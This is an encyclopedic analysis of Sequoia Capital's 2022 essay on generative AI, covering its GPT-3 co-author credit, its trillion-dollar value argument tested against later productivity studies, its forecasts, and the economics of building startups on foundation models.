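# "Generative AI: A Creative New World", the 2022 Sequoia essay by Sonya Huang and Pat Grady

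## Who wrote the essay, and what GPT-3 contributed

*Generative AI: A Creative New World* is a September 2022 essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital about software that produces text, computer code and pictures. Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, two partners at the firm, wrote it and credited OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as their co-author. They argued that such software would reach every industry that depends on original human work, and that the gains could be worth trillions of dollars. About ten weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most people to this kind of software.

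The best-supported publication date is Monday, 19 September 2022. Upcarta's catalogue entry, *Generative AI* (2022), gives that date, as does *Generative AI* (2023), a blog post that cites the essay and misspells its third author as "GTP-3". Workweek's newsletter *AI Arrives* (2022), dated Friday, 30 September, puts the essay's publication "earlier this week". A Chinese translation, *AI创作,一门万亿美元的大生意?* (2022) ("AI creation, a trillion-dollar business?"), was online by the morning of 28 September, so if Workweek was right, the translators had about a day. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the newsletter writer was imprecise about the week.

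### Sequoia and the two partners

Sequoia is a venture capital firm that Don Valentine founded in California in 1972. It collects money from outside investors, buys stakes in young private companies, and profits years later if some of those stakes sell for far more than it paid. Most of the money comes from universities, foundations and other nonprofits, according to *Pat Grady*, a profile on the firm's website. The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) lists Apple, Google, YouTube and WhatsApp among Sequoia's investments, and repeats an estimate that companies the firm backed make up around a fifth of the Nasdaq index.

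Such a firm publishes essays mostly because it needs the right founders to call it before they call a rival. "We don't make money by getting a good deal," Grady told Business Insider in *Sequoia Capital partner Pat Grady is redefining AI investments* (2024), meaning that picking the best people matters more than the price. An essay is an inexpensive way to meet those people. It shows founders that the partners follow the field and which products they would like to fund. This one ends with a section headed "Call for Startups" and both partners' email addresses. Workweek soon remarked, "They're literally requesting people start new AI companies." The day after the essay appeared, Saam Motamedi of the rival firm Greylock published his own piece, *Words into Action* (2022), on language models.

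Grady was the senior of the two. He had been a partner since 2007, according to Sequoia Capital's *Meet Pat* (2019). 20VC's *Sequoia's Pat Grady on What Sequoia Is Focused On Today* (2019) reported that he was co-leading the team that invests in companies past their first stage. His best-known investments were in the business software companies Zoom, Okta and HubSpot. Since November 2025 he has run Sequoia jointly with Alfred Lin. Huang had worked at Goldman Sachs and in private equity before she joined Sequoia. In her Sequoia Capital profile, *Sonya Huang*, she recalls training neural networks on brain scans and astrophysics data at college. Both were investors by profession who followed AI research closely.

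Huang and Grady wrote about software that was new and that most people had never used. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, continues whatever text a user gives it. In *A Survey on GPT-3*, Zong and Krishnamachari (2022) found that people used it for chatbots, programming, creative work and business tasks, and listed bias and made-up answers among its problems. GitHub Copilot suggested code while a programmer typed. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion turned written descriptions into pictures. Huang and Grady observed that people mostly reached these models through add-ons to other programs, such as a code editor, Photoshop or the chat service Discord. Their examples do not include a general-purpose chatbot.

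### Generative and analytical AI

Huang and Grady open the essay by distinguishing analytical AI from generative AI. Analytical AI, which they also call traditional AI, finds patterns in existing data. Their examples are detecting fraud and spam, estimating delivery times, and choosing which TikTok video to show next. With generative AI, they write, "the machine is generating something new rather than analyzing something that already exists."

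Researchers have since made much the same distinction. *Generative AI in the Wild* (2024), an interview study of 18 creative professionals, describes conventional AI as used for analysis, decisions and automation, and generative AI as used for new content. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review for the creative industries, defines generative AI a little more carefully, as producing output that resembles the training data without being identical to it. This wording seems better, because "something new" could suggest that the output doesn't draw on what people made before.

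How firm is the line? Take code completion. A programmer types the start of a function, and Copilot supplies the rest. The underlying model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, x, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole completion y₁ … yₙ is therefore a product:

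P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor on the right is a classification, like a spam filter's, except that GPT-3 has about 50,000 possible answers instead of two. So a text generator is mechanically a pattern-finder running in a loop.

A spam filter can return only one of two labels, and TikTok's recommender can return only videos that somebody has already uploaded. By contrast, twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ different sequences, and nobody has ever written down more than a tiny fraction of them. For that reason Copilot counts as generative, which is how Huang and Grady classify it. Their definition is based on what a system produces, so it reveals very little about how the system works. A phone keyboard that suggests a single next word is a borderline case.

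Translation is a harder case for Huang and Grady's claim that until recently machines could do only analysis and "rote cognitive labor". A translated sentence is new text, though the original fixes its meaning and few people would call the program creative. Machines had also been translating passably for years. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, used translation as its main test, and Huang and Grady cite that paper. Translation fits their claim only if it counts as rote, which translators would dispute. There was a real break in 2022, but it was less abrupt than the essay's opening suggests.

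A *foundation model* is a large model that a developer has trained on broad data, so that many different products can run on it. GPT-3 is one, since it can draft an advertisement, summarise a contract or complete a line of code, depending on the text a user gives it. Researchers at Stanford coined the term in 2021. Huang and Grady used the terms "large models" and "platform layer" in 2022 and adopted "foundation models" a year later, in Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act Two*.

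*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model. It adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during the original training, using a smaller and narrower set of examples, such as legal contracts. This costs far less than training from scratch. Huang and Grady expected application makers to fine-tune on their own users' data, both to get better results on one kind of problem and to use a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model in the GPT-3.5 series, according to *Advances in Artificial Intelligence*.

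### What Sequoia already owned

Sequoia had invested in this field before it published the essay. According to both partners' profiles, it partnered with OpenAI, the maker of GPT-3, in 2021 and with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in 2022. Huang's profile also lists 2022 partnerships with Glean, which makes search software for companies, and Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses. The profiles don't include months, so some of the 2022 deals may have come after the essay. Eric Newcomer first reported the Fireworks investment in October, as he recalls in *Generative AI Startups Are Burning White Hot* (2022).

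Huang and Grady wrote that Sequoia had "already made a number of investments in this landscape" but did not name any. They also wrote that GPT-3 "stands out" among language models and called it a giant leap over its predecessor. That was a common and fair opinion in 2022, but they did not disclose that Sequoia had invested in OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3.

The same investment also counts in Huang and Grady's favour. They had backed the idea with money well before ChatGPT made it fashionable, so the essay wasn't written in hindsight. Huang now writes that she met the OpenAI team more than a year before ChatGPT, and that their first meeting made it clear that scaling up the transformer was "equivalent to the discovery of fire". She wrote that after the investment had succeeded, on a page that also lists investments from 2026, so the 2021 investment date is stronger evidence of what Sequoia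 believed at the time.

### GPT-3 as co-author

Huang and Grady say in a postscript that they co-wrote the essay with GPT-3. It "did not spit out the entire article", they write, but it helped them past writer's block, produced "entire sentences and paragraphs of text" and suggested uses for generative AI. They describe the experience as a taste of how people and computers may come to work together. They made the illustrations with Midjourney.

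Of GPT-3's contributions, only the sentences and paragraphs amount to writing in the ordinary sense. A colleague who helps someone get past a blank page or suggests ideas usually gets a line of thanks. The postscript leaves out which passages came from GPT-3, what the partners typed to get them, and how heavily they edited the results. Without those details, readers can't judge the claim or tell whether GPT-3 wrote, say, a third of the essay or a twentieth.

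Huang and Grady could have marked the passages GPT-3 wrote, but they only credited it in the byline. Six months earlier, Hoffman (2022) had also used GPT-3 to help write *How AI Is Changing The Way We Write*, an article for the investment company Fidelity, and she printed all of GPT-3's passages in green. Her readers could see for themselves what she called "a mixed bag, fascinating but at times quite strange".

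The versions of GPT-3 available in the summer of 2022 were trained on text from no later than 2021, so GPT-3 could not have described that year's products, such as Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, from its training data alone. Huang and Grady must have written those parts or given it the facts. It is more plausible that GPT-3 wrote general passages, such as the list of industries that generative AI might change, but that is a guess.

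The blogger Stephen Arnold criticised the essay in *Sequoia on AI*, posted on ArnoldIT on 10 April 2023. He quoted the postscript and a sentence saying that the best companies win by "executing relentlessly" on a loop between user data and model performance. He objected that "performance" was vague, and that success, on this account, had to do with users rather than with accuracy, freedom from bias or openness. He also found it odd that a firm whose business is money never used the word. He suggested that the software might have missed the point or that the partners might not have thought it through. Either way, he thought the result read like a class project that was "good enough".

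Arnold is right that the word "money" does not appear, but he makes too much of its absence. The third paragraph contains a promise of economic value "and commensurate market cap", which is an investor's way of talking about money, and the essay ends with a request for founders to get in touch. His complaint about vagueness is better. It also illustrates the problem with leaving GPT-3's text unmarked. He mocked both a venture capitalist and a language model because he could not tell which one he was criticising.

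Scientific publishers faced the same question a few months after the essay, when research papers began to list ChatGPT as an author. *Nature* announced in a January 2023 editorial, *Tools such as ChatGPT threaten transparent science*, that no language model may be credited as an author, because authorship "carries with it accountability for the work" (quoted in NISO's *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT*, 2023) and software cannot take that responsibility. The editor-in-chief of *Science* took the same position that month in Thorp (2023), *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author*. His journals also banned all AI-generated text and treated any breach as scientific misconduct, according to a summary by NIEHS, a US government health institute.

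COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, gave another reason against listing an AI tool as an author: it is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest. GPT-3 could hardly have disclosed that Sequoia, its co-authors' employer, had invested in its maker, OpenAI. The American Mathematical Society, which adopted COPE's statement, dates it to February 2023 in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Purdy, in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, later found that every policy he examined ruled out AI authors. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), the philosopher Neil Levy objects that an author need not be able to answer for a paper, though he accepts that an AI cannot.

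None of these rules applies to a company's blog, and Huang and Grady broke no norm of their trade. In practice, though, only the two of them answered for the essay. They were the guests on the chip maker NVIDIA's podcast episode *Sequoia Capital’s Pat Grady and Sonya Huang on Generative AI*, and in 2023 they reviewed their predictions and listed the ones they had got wrong.

Huang and Grady (2023) shared the byline of *Generative AI's Act Two* with GPT-4, OpenAI's next major model after GPT-3. This time they did not explain what the model had done, and only joked at the end that "our third coauthor" had no email address yet. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act o1* (2024) followed in October, and an older version of the firm's homepage lists it as the work of Huang, Grady and o1. The essay was mainly about o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, but again the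 partners did not explain the model's part in the writing.

Pat Grady and Sonya Huang dropped the AI credit in their later essay, *2026: This is AGI*. The byline on Sequoia Capital's later homepage lists only the two of them, and in the essay they thank ten people for reading drafts but don't thank any software. They don't say whether they stopped writing with AI or stopped thinking it worth a mention. The omission is odd in an essay that tells founders AI agents will soon "feel like colleagues".

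## The argument that generative AI would create trillions of dollars in value

Huang and Grady make their economic case in three sentences near the top of *Generative AI: A Creative New World*. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Knowledge work and creative work employ billions of people.
2. Generative AI can make these people at least 10% more efficient, more creative, or both.
3. Therefore, generative AI "has the potential to generate trillions of dollars of economic value".

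They don't mention wages, so readers have to supply a figure to get from 10% to trillions. Suppose there are one billion such workers, and each produces $20,000 worth of work a year. Then:

1,000,000,000 × $20,000 × 10% = $2 trillion a year

The arithmetic works with fairly modest inputs. The number of workers is the least reliable of them. Huang and Grady give no source for "billions" of knowledge workers, and the world employs roughly three and a half billion people, a great many of whom farm, build, drive or clean. But this hardly matters, since a 10% gain for half a billion workers producing $40,000 each would still be worth $2 trillion.

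The bigger problem is what the calculation leaves out. It assumes that all of these people use generative AI for all of their work. It also assumes that an hour saved becomes an hour of other useful work, rather than a longer lunch or a report that nobody reads. Let *a* be the share of the work on which people use the software, and *c* the share of the saved time that turns into something of value:

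annual value = workers × output per worker × 10% × *a* × *c*

If *a* is a quarter and *c* is a half, the $2 trillion falls to $250 billion. These fractions are invented, but Huang and Grady in effect set both to one. Their claim is still defensible because they wrote "has the potential", and the potential gain assumes that everybody uses the software and wastes none of the time it saves. The 10% could also be much too low. With the same fractions, an 80% gain would bring the total back to $2 trillion.

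For an investor there is one more unstated premise, which is that the companies selling the software keep a good part of the gain.

### Creation at almost no cost

Huang and Grady also describe a "dream" in which generative AI pushes the marginal cost of creation and knowledge work "down towards zero". Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, such as a logo or a contract. They expect this to produce great economic value "and commensurate market cap", meaning that companies' stock market value would rise in proportion.

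Creating economic value doesn't necessarily create a matching amount of market value. Suppose a designer charges $200 for a logo, and software can now produce an equally good one for $1. If a single company owns the software, it can charge $150 and keep most of the difference. If twenty companies offer much the same thing, they will undercut one another until the price is not far above $1. The logo is still worth $200 to the client, but the client now keeps nearly all of that value. A company's market value depends on the profits investors expect from it, and in the second case there would be very little profit. Cheap creation is therefore good for investors only where something limits competition.

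The cost of a whole job also falls more slowly than the cost of the part that a machine takes over. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, cites Software.com's monitoring of 250,000 developers, which found that the median developer writes code for 52 minutes a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. If software did all of that instantly and for free, the developer would save 11% of the week, which only just meets Huang and Grady's 10%. To save much more, AI also has to work out what to build, test it, and check other people's code. Coding agents, which carry out many-step tasks without a person guiding each step, had begun to do some of this by 2026.

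### Testing the 10%

The best early evidence for the 10% comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support workers at a large software firm. The firm gave them a GPT-based chat assistant that suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Because the firm introduced the assistant in stages, the economists could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour.

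The gains varied widely among agents. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour, and agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The best agents gained very little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Some of the benefit came from learning, because agents who had used the assistant still worked faster during outages, when it offered no suggestions, than they had before they first used it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported the same main figures in the version that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025.

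For this job, the 10% premise holds on average but fails for the most experienced workers. That matters for a claim about "billions" of workers, because many of them are already good at their jobs.

Software is a better test of skilled work, and the results there have changed quickly. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported an early experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster than those without it. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated a time saving of about 21%, with a wide margin of error, among 96 Google engineers given a more realistic task. The researchers chose the task in both studies, and language models are unusually well suited to small, self-contained programs.

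Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, used real work instead. They are researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average, and asked each to list tasks that needed doing anyway. For each of the 246 tasks, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. The researchers then calculated

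*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so that a negative *S* means time saved. Beforehand, the developers expected an *S* of −24%. The measured result was +19%, meaning that tasks took longer with AI. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts, whom Becker and colleagues had asked for forecasts, were further off, at −39% and −38%.

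This was a small trial on large, mature projects with strict standards, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying its results to other settings or to later models. The gap between how fast people felt they worked and their measured speed is probably the more lasting result, and it makes surveys of AI productivity harder to trust.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. In a February update, METR (2026) gave an *S* of −18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and −4% for the new recruits. Both estimates have margins of error that include zero. METR thinks both probably understate the benefit of AI, because the people who gained most from it were avoiding the experiment. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without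 it. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this problem worse.

An *S* of −18% means a developer can finish about 22% more tasks in the same time. If that estimate is roughly right, then within about a year experienced developers went from losing time with AI to exceeding Huang and Grady's 10% figure.

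### Time saved and value gained

People who save time with AI often spend it on things they would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, so the measured time saving is large, but the dashboard isn't very important to the project. This is the *c* in the calculation above, and METR tried to measure it by asking 349 technical workers about value and speed separately. The median answer for speed was three times faster, while three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

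Even the value figures are probably too high. The respondents also put their gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown that same spring, among different people. METR's own staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect finished work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also not random, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

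METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses 5,305 records of seven staff members working with the coding agent Claude Code, rather than asking people how they feel. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff actually spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain in productivity. Epoch AI, a research group that used a similar method on OpenAI's Codex project, explains that such figures run high because some of the code would have been too expensive to write without AI.

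Adoption, the *a* in the calculation, is also lower than it looks when a company buys the software for its staff. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, the weakest fifth of agents followed a generative AI tool's suggestions about 39% of the time, and the strongest fifth about 18%. Most of the suggestions therefore went unused. The difference between the groups fits the finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that less skilled workers have the most to gain.

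Within a year, Huang and Grady reported in *Generative AI's Act Two* that only 14% of a typical generative AI app's monthly users opened it on a given day, against 85% for WhatsApp. They concluded that people were "not finding enough value" to use these products daily. They put the revenue of generative AI startups at more than $1 billion, which was quick growth for a new industry but about a two-thousandth of $2 trillion. Revenue can understate value, since a customer may gain far more than the price. Usage has grown a great deal since then, at least among programmers. According to METR's February update, Claude Code alone was writing about 4% of the code changes submitted on GitHub.

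None of these studies can confirm that generative AI would create trillions of dollars in value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study was not designed to measure effects on total employment or wages. They had no wage data, so they could not tell how the workers and the firm divided the 15% productivity gain. The essay's 10% seems to have been a cautious guess for people who use generative AI on work that suits it, and by 2026 it was probably too low for programmers. It is still unknown whether it holds for the average knowledge worker.

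### Copilot and "nearly 40%" of code

The essay's only productivity figure for a specific product is for GitHub Copilot, which Huang and Grady write "is now generating nearly 40% of code in the projects where it is installed". GitHub made a narrower claim in June 2022, when it opened Copilot to all developers, covering files where developers had turned Copilot on and popular programming languages such as Python.

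Huang and Grady probably just paraphrased loosely, but changing files to projects makes the claim much bigger. If a project has 100 files of equal length, and Copilot writes 40% of the code in the 20 files where programmers use it, it has written 8% of the project.

Neither version measures productivity, although Huang and Grady offer the figure as evidence that Copilot makes developers "much more productive". Becker and colleagues point out that AI can produce longer code that does the same job, so counting lines can show a gain where there is none. In 2023 Huang and Grady replaced the figure with a better one, that Copilot made developers "55% more efficient". This matches the experiment by Peng and colleagues, so it is based on one short task. It also understates the gain on that task. Peng and colleagues found that developers using Copilot took 55.8% less time, which means they could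 do more than twice as much per hour.

### The timetable to 2030

Huang and Grady also charted how they expected the models to progress and which applications would become possible as a result. The chart ran to 2030, though they added that "2025 and beyond is just a guess". The Decoder summarised it in a caption, writing that by 2030 generative AI for code, language and images would largely replace human labour or comprehensively complement it. That description is broad enough to cover both a world in which every programmer has lost their job and one in which they all have a good assistant.

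In their most ambitious forecasts, Huang and Grady write that if readers allow themselves to "dream multiple decades out", they can imagine turning text into a Pixar film, or games like Roblox that generate rich worlds as fast as players can think of them. The Decoder paired this with a bolder forecast from David Holz, the head of Midjourney, who expected real-time generated content at 30 frames per second in as little as two years and, within ten years, consoles that generate whole game worlds.

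A year later, Huang and Grady listed what they had got wrong, starting with how fast AI would progress. They had expected it to be "nearly a decade" before AI could write code like an intern, make Hollywood-quality video or speak without sounding mechanical. As evidence that "the future has arrived at warp speed", they pointed to ElevenLabs' synthetic voices on TikTok and to a festival of AI films run by the video company Runway. The voices are good evidence, but the festival is weaker because a short film edited together from the best clips is far from Hollywood quality. They were right in 2023 that their forecast had been too slow, but it was rather early to say that AI video had reached that standard.

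Huang and Grady had already corrected one forecast. On 28 September 2022, the Chinese site Huxiu published the essay's English text below its translation. In that copy, Huang and Grady write that video and 3D models "are further behind" and that readers should expect basic ones "in the next 1-2 years". In the version now on Sequoia's website, they write that these models are "coming up the curve quickly" and that research organisations are releasing them "as we speak". The page does not mention the change.

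Huang and Grady probably updated the essay because video systems appeared sooner than they had expected. On 29 September, the day after Huxiu's copy appeared, Meta showed a system that turned text into short videos, and Google showed one the following week. Updating a web page is harmless in itself, but a reader today will think that Huang and Grady predicted this, when they had expected to wait a year or two for something that arrived in about ten days.

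Code generation has advanced the most since 2022, when Copilot was finishing off functions. By 2026, coding agents could complete some programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day.

For text, Huang and Grady predicted longer and better writing, with drafts that would improve until they were "good enough to use as the final product". By January 2026 they took this for granted. Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* describes an AI agent that spends 31 minutes looking for someone to hire. It searches conference talks, drops the candidates who have just changed jobs, and settles on one person. It then writes her a tailored email, which is the least surprising of these steps.

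AI-generated images were good enough for finished work before the essay came out. Huang and Grady wrote in 2022 that people were using AI output for "prototypes or first drafts", but they illustrated the essay with finished pictures from Midjourney. A year later, Sequoia credited the animation at the top of *Generative AI's Act Two* to Midjourney, Runway and James Buckhouse, who worked at the firm.

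Game worlds are further off, though nowhere near "multiple decades" away. In June 2026, Roblox (2026) announced that a group of AI founders was joining it to work on what Huang and Grady had imagined. They plan to combine Roblox's game engine, which keeps track of objects and players, with world models from Morpheus AI, which generate the picture. Roblox calls this "the missing piece" for photorealistic worlds that many players can share. One difficulty is consistency, since a generated street should look the same when a player comes back to it. Roblox was still assembling the team at the time, which suggests that the product was some way off.

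### A full day's work by 2028

Huang and Grady made their next dated forecast in January 2026, in *2026: This is AGI*. They wrote that agents could "probably work reliably for ~30 minutes". They expected agents to handle tasks that take a human expert a full day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

These dates extend a trend that METR publishes. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. Huang and Grady assumed that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. Going from 30 minutes to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months, which leads to spring 2028. Their later dates are rougher. A working year is about 250 working days, or eight more doublings, which would put it in early 2033.

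Growth soon outpaced this trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about METR's revised 2026 data, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post also predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR has since reported that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

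Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, met the 2028 forecast on METR's measure almost as soon as the forecast was made. It reached 719 minutes, or about twelve hours, according to Dubach. But METR's measure requires success only half the time, which is too low a rate to count as "reliably", the word Huang and Grady used.

Huang and Grady don't say what success rate they had in mind, though their figures give a rough idea. In the month that they put reliable work at 30 minutes, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, cited a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about ten times as long. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.6 in February, its twelve-hour time horizon would mean about an hour and a quarter of reliable work. Reaching an eight-hour day would take a little under three more doublings, which is about ten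 months at the faster pace, or nineteen if each doubling took seven months, as Huang and Grady assumed. Either way, agents would get there before 2028. But the ratio may well have changed, and METR's tasks are tidier than most people's jobs.

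## Foundation models as a platform for startups

Huang and Grady expected startups to earn a good part of these trillions by building products on models that other companies had trained. *Generative AI* divides the history of the field into four waves to explain why 2022 was a good year to begin.

Huang and Grady describe four waves of AI development. In the first, before 2015, small models were good enough for analytical AI but could not write like a person. The second was a race to build larger models. Huang and Grady write that the computing power used to train them grew by six orders of magnitude between 2015 and 2020, which works out to a doubling about every three months. The larger models wrote far better, but they were expensive and hard to run, and many were open only to invited testers. In the third wave, from 2022, costs fell and more developers gained access, sometimes to models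 they could download for free. Huang and Grady expected the fourth wave to bring "killer apps", products so useful that people adopt a new technology just to use them.

Huang and Grady date the fourth wave "Now", though it was really a forecast, since they describe the existing applications as "somewhat gimmicky and thin". The forecast soon came true with ChatGPT. In 2023 they wrote that it had reached 100 million monthly users in six weeks, compared with two and a half years for Instagram. But OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own model, whereas the essay is mostly about startups that build on other companies' models.

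### The comparison with the iPhone

Huang and Grady compared foundation models to smartphones. Phones gave developers access to location data, cameras and mobile internet, and within a few years there were products like Uber that depended on them. They expected models to lead to a similar wave of applications because they thought the platform layer was becoming stable and models were increasingly free and open source.

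The comparison between foundation models and smartphones works only if the companies that make the models stay out of their customers' markets, which Huang and Grady don't discuss. Apple stayed out of Uber's business because making phones had taught it little about running a taxi service. But in 2013 it built a torch that used the camera flash into the iPhone's software, which left users little reason to install torch apps from other developers.

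Many generative AI products would be easy for the maker of the underlying model to offer itself. A copywriting startup, for example, sells text written by a model it pays to use. To compete with the startup, the model's maker needs little more than a text box and customers.

Access also has to stay cheap and open, and the comparison has held up better on this point. Startups usually pay to use a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. According to Sequoia Capital, the price per token of GPT-4 fell by 98% in about a year. Startups can also download and run open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights.

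The models that startups build on have changed quickly. In *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, Azhar (2026) found from the stock market filing of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, that models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of its revenue. iPhone developers, by contrast, could count on GPS working in much the same way for years. A startup that builds on Claude gets a better model every few months without doing any work, but so do its rivals, and any feature that made up for the old model's weaknesses may become worthless.

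### The little brain and the big brain

GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion belong to what Huang and Grady call the platform layer, and the products startups build on them belong to the application layer. They describe an application as a user interface plus a "little brain" that sits on top of a "big brain", the large general model. In a copywriting tool, for example, the big brain supplies fluent English and general information about kettles, and the little brain adapts the copy for a client who sells kettles to students and doesn't want exclamation marks.

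The essay's image of an app as a "little brain" on top of a large model's "big brain" blurs an important choice. A startup can leave the large model as it is and add its own instructions and examples to each request, paying the model's maker every time. Or, as Huang and Grady also suggest, it can fine-tune a smaller model until it no longer needs the large one for that job, which makes the startup a small model company itself.

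### The data flywheel

Investors call a lasting advantage a moat, because it keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. Huang and Grady thought that the best startups would get theirs from a data flywheel, a loop in which more use yields more data, more data a better model, and a better model more use. In a copywriting tool it might work like this:

1. A marketer asks for an email about a kettle. The tool offers three drafts, and she picks the one that begins "Revolutionise your mornings".
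2. She changes the opening to "Boils in 90 seconds" and sends the email. The tool stores her request, the three drafts and her final version.
3. The startup fine-tunes its model on thousands of these records, so that the model gives a higher probability to wording like hers. Her choice of draft is useful too, since it shows which of the three she preferred.
4. The next marketer gets a draft that needs less editing. He recommends the tool to a colleague, whose edits go into the same store.

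How much of an advantage is this? Suppose that users edit 80% of drafts when the startup has stored 1,000 edits, and that each doubling of the store cuts this share by a tenth. (All of these numbers are invented.) With *n* stored edits, the share of drafts that users still have to edit is

share(*n*) = 80% × 0.9^(log₂(*n* ÷ 1,000))

After a million edits, 28% of the startup's drafts still need editing. A rival with 100,000 edits is at 40%, and customers would probably notice the difference. Then a model maker releases a general model whose drafts need editing only 25% of the time, even without fine-tuning. Both startups are now behind anyone who rents the new model. They can fine-tune again with the edits they have, but they will gain less from it because the new model already avoids phrases like "Revolutionise your mornings".

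Starting the flywheel is also difficult, because a startup needs users to improve its model but needs a good model to attract them. Huang and Grady suggest starting as a plugin, an add-on to software that people already have. The copywriting tool might first appear as a button inside an email program, where marketers could try it without changing their habits. With enough users and data, it could become a separate program and try to replace the email program.

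The owner of the email program can anticipate this. It controls the plugin's access to users and can add a similar button itself. GitHub Copilot, the most successful plugin in the essay, is poor evidence that a startup can grow from a plugin into a standalone product, because Microsoft owns both GitHub and Visual Studio Code, a popular editor that Copilot plugs into. Cursor, the best-known startup in the same market, skipped the plugin stage and released a complete code editor in 2023.

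### Doubts about the moats

In early 2023, Matt Bornstein, Guido Appenzeller and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz looked for lasting competitive advantages in generative AI and found almost none. Applications were hard to tell apart because they ran on similar models. Models were likely to become alike because their makers trained similar designs on similar data. Even the cloud providers, which rent out computers, ran the same chips.

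The three investors also estimated that application companies spent about 20–40% of their revenue on fine-tuning and inference (the computing a model does each time it answers), and that model providers spent about half of theirs on cloud computing. At those rates, if a customer paid the copywriting tool $100, about $30 might go to a model provider, which would pass $15 on to a cloud company. They concluded that 10–20% of all generative AI revenue reached the cloud providers. That estimate was probably too low, because some application companies rented computers directly from cloud providers, which then got the whole $30.

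Bornstein and his colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that there were no "systemic moats" anywhere. In the same article, they credited the chip maker Nvidia with strong moats, built through decades of work on its chips and the software around them, and called it perhaps the biggest winner so far. They were more convincing about applications, where many companies kept only 50–60% of their revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, and some were starting to lose new customers.

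As a rule of thumb, Huang and Grady suggested that one company will probably make both the model and the product if the AI itself is what sets the product apart. If AI is one of many features, the model and the product can come from different companies.

Huang and Grady conceded much of this in September 2023. They still expected the layers to separate, but admitted that this "hasn't cleanly happened yet" and that the most successful products were vertically integrated, meaning that the same company made the model and the product. ChatGPT and Midjourney fit both that description and a16z's rule. Huang and Grady had also failed to foresee the shortage of GPUs, the chips that run these models. For many companies, getting chips had become harder than finding customers, and some charged users a subscription to skip the queue. Established companies had responded faster than Huang and Grady expected,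 with products such as Google's chatbot Bard and Adobe's image generator Firefly.

The most damaging concession Huang and Grady later made was that the data application companies generate "does not create an insurmountable moat", and that the next foundation models "may very well obliterate" any advantage it gave. In 2022 they had relied mainly on the data flywheel to explain how a startup could stay ahead. They later put more faith in workflows and networks of users. If a marketing team keeps its calendar, approvals and house style in a copywriting tool, switching is a nuisance even if a rival tool writes better emails. This is a real advantage, but business software companies had always relied on it, and the established ones already had customers.

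### "Just a wrapper"

Critics called many of these startups wrappers, meaning thin products around somebody else's model. Sequoia Capital replied in *Generative AI's Act o1* (October 2024) that wrappers had turned out to be one of the few sound ways to build lasting value. The best of them had become what Huang and Grady call "cognitive architectures". They typically send each task to whichever of several models suits it, look up the customer's documents, check the output against rules, and split a job into steps as a person would. Huang and Grady's main example is Factory, a startup that sells coding agents called "droids". A droid works out which parts of a program depend on one another, proposes changes, adds tests and asks a person to review the result.

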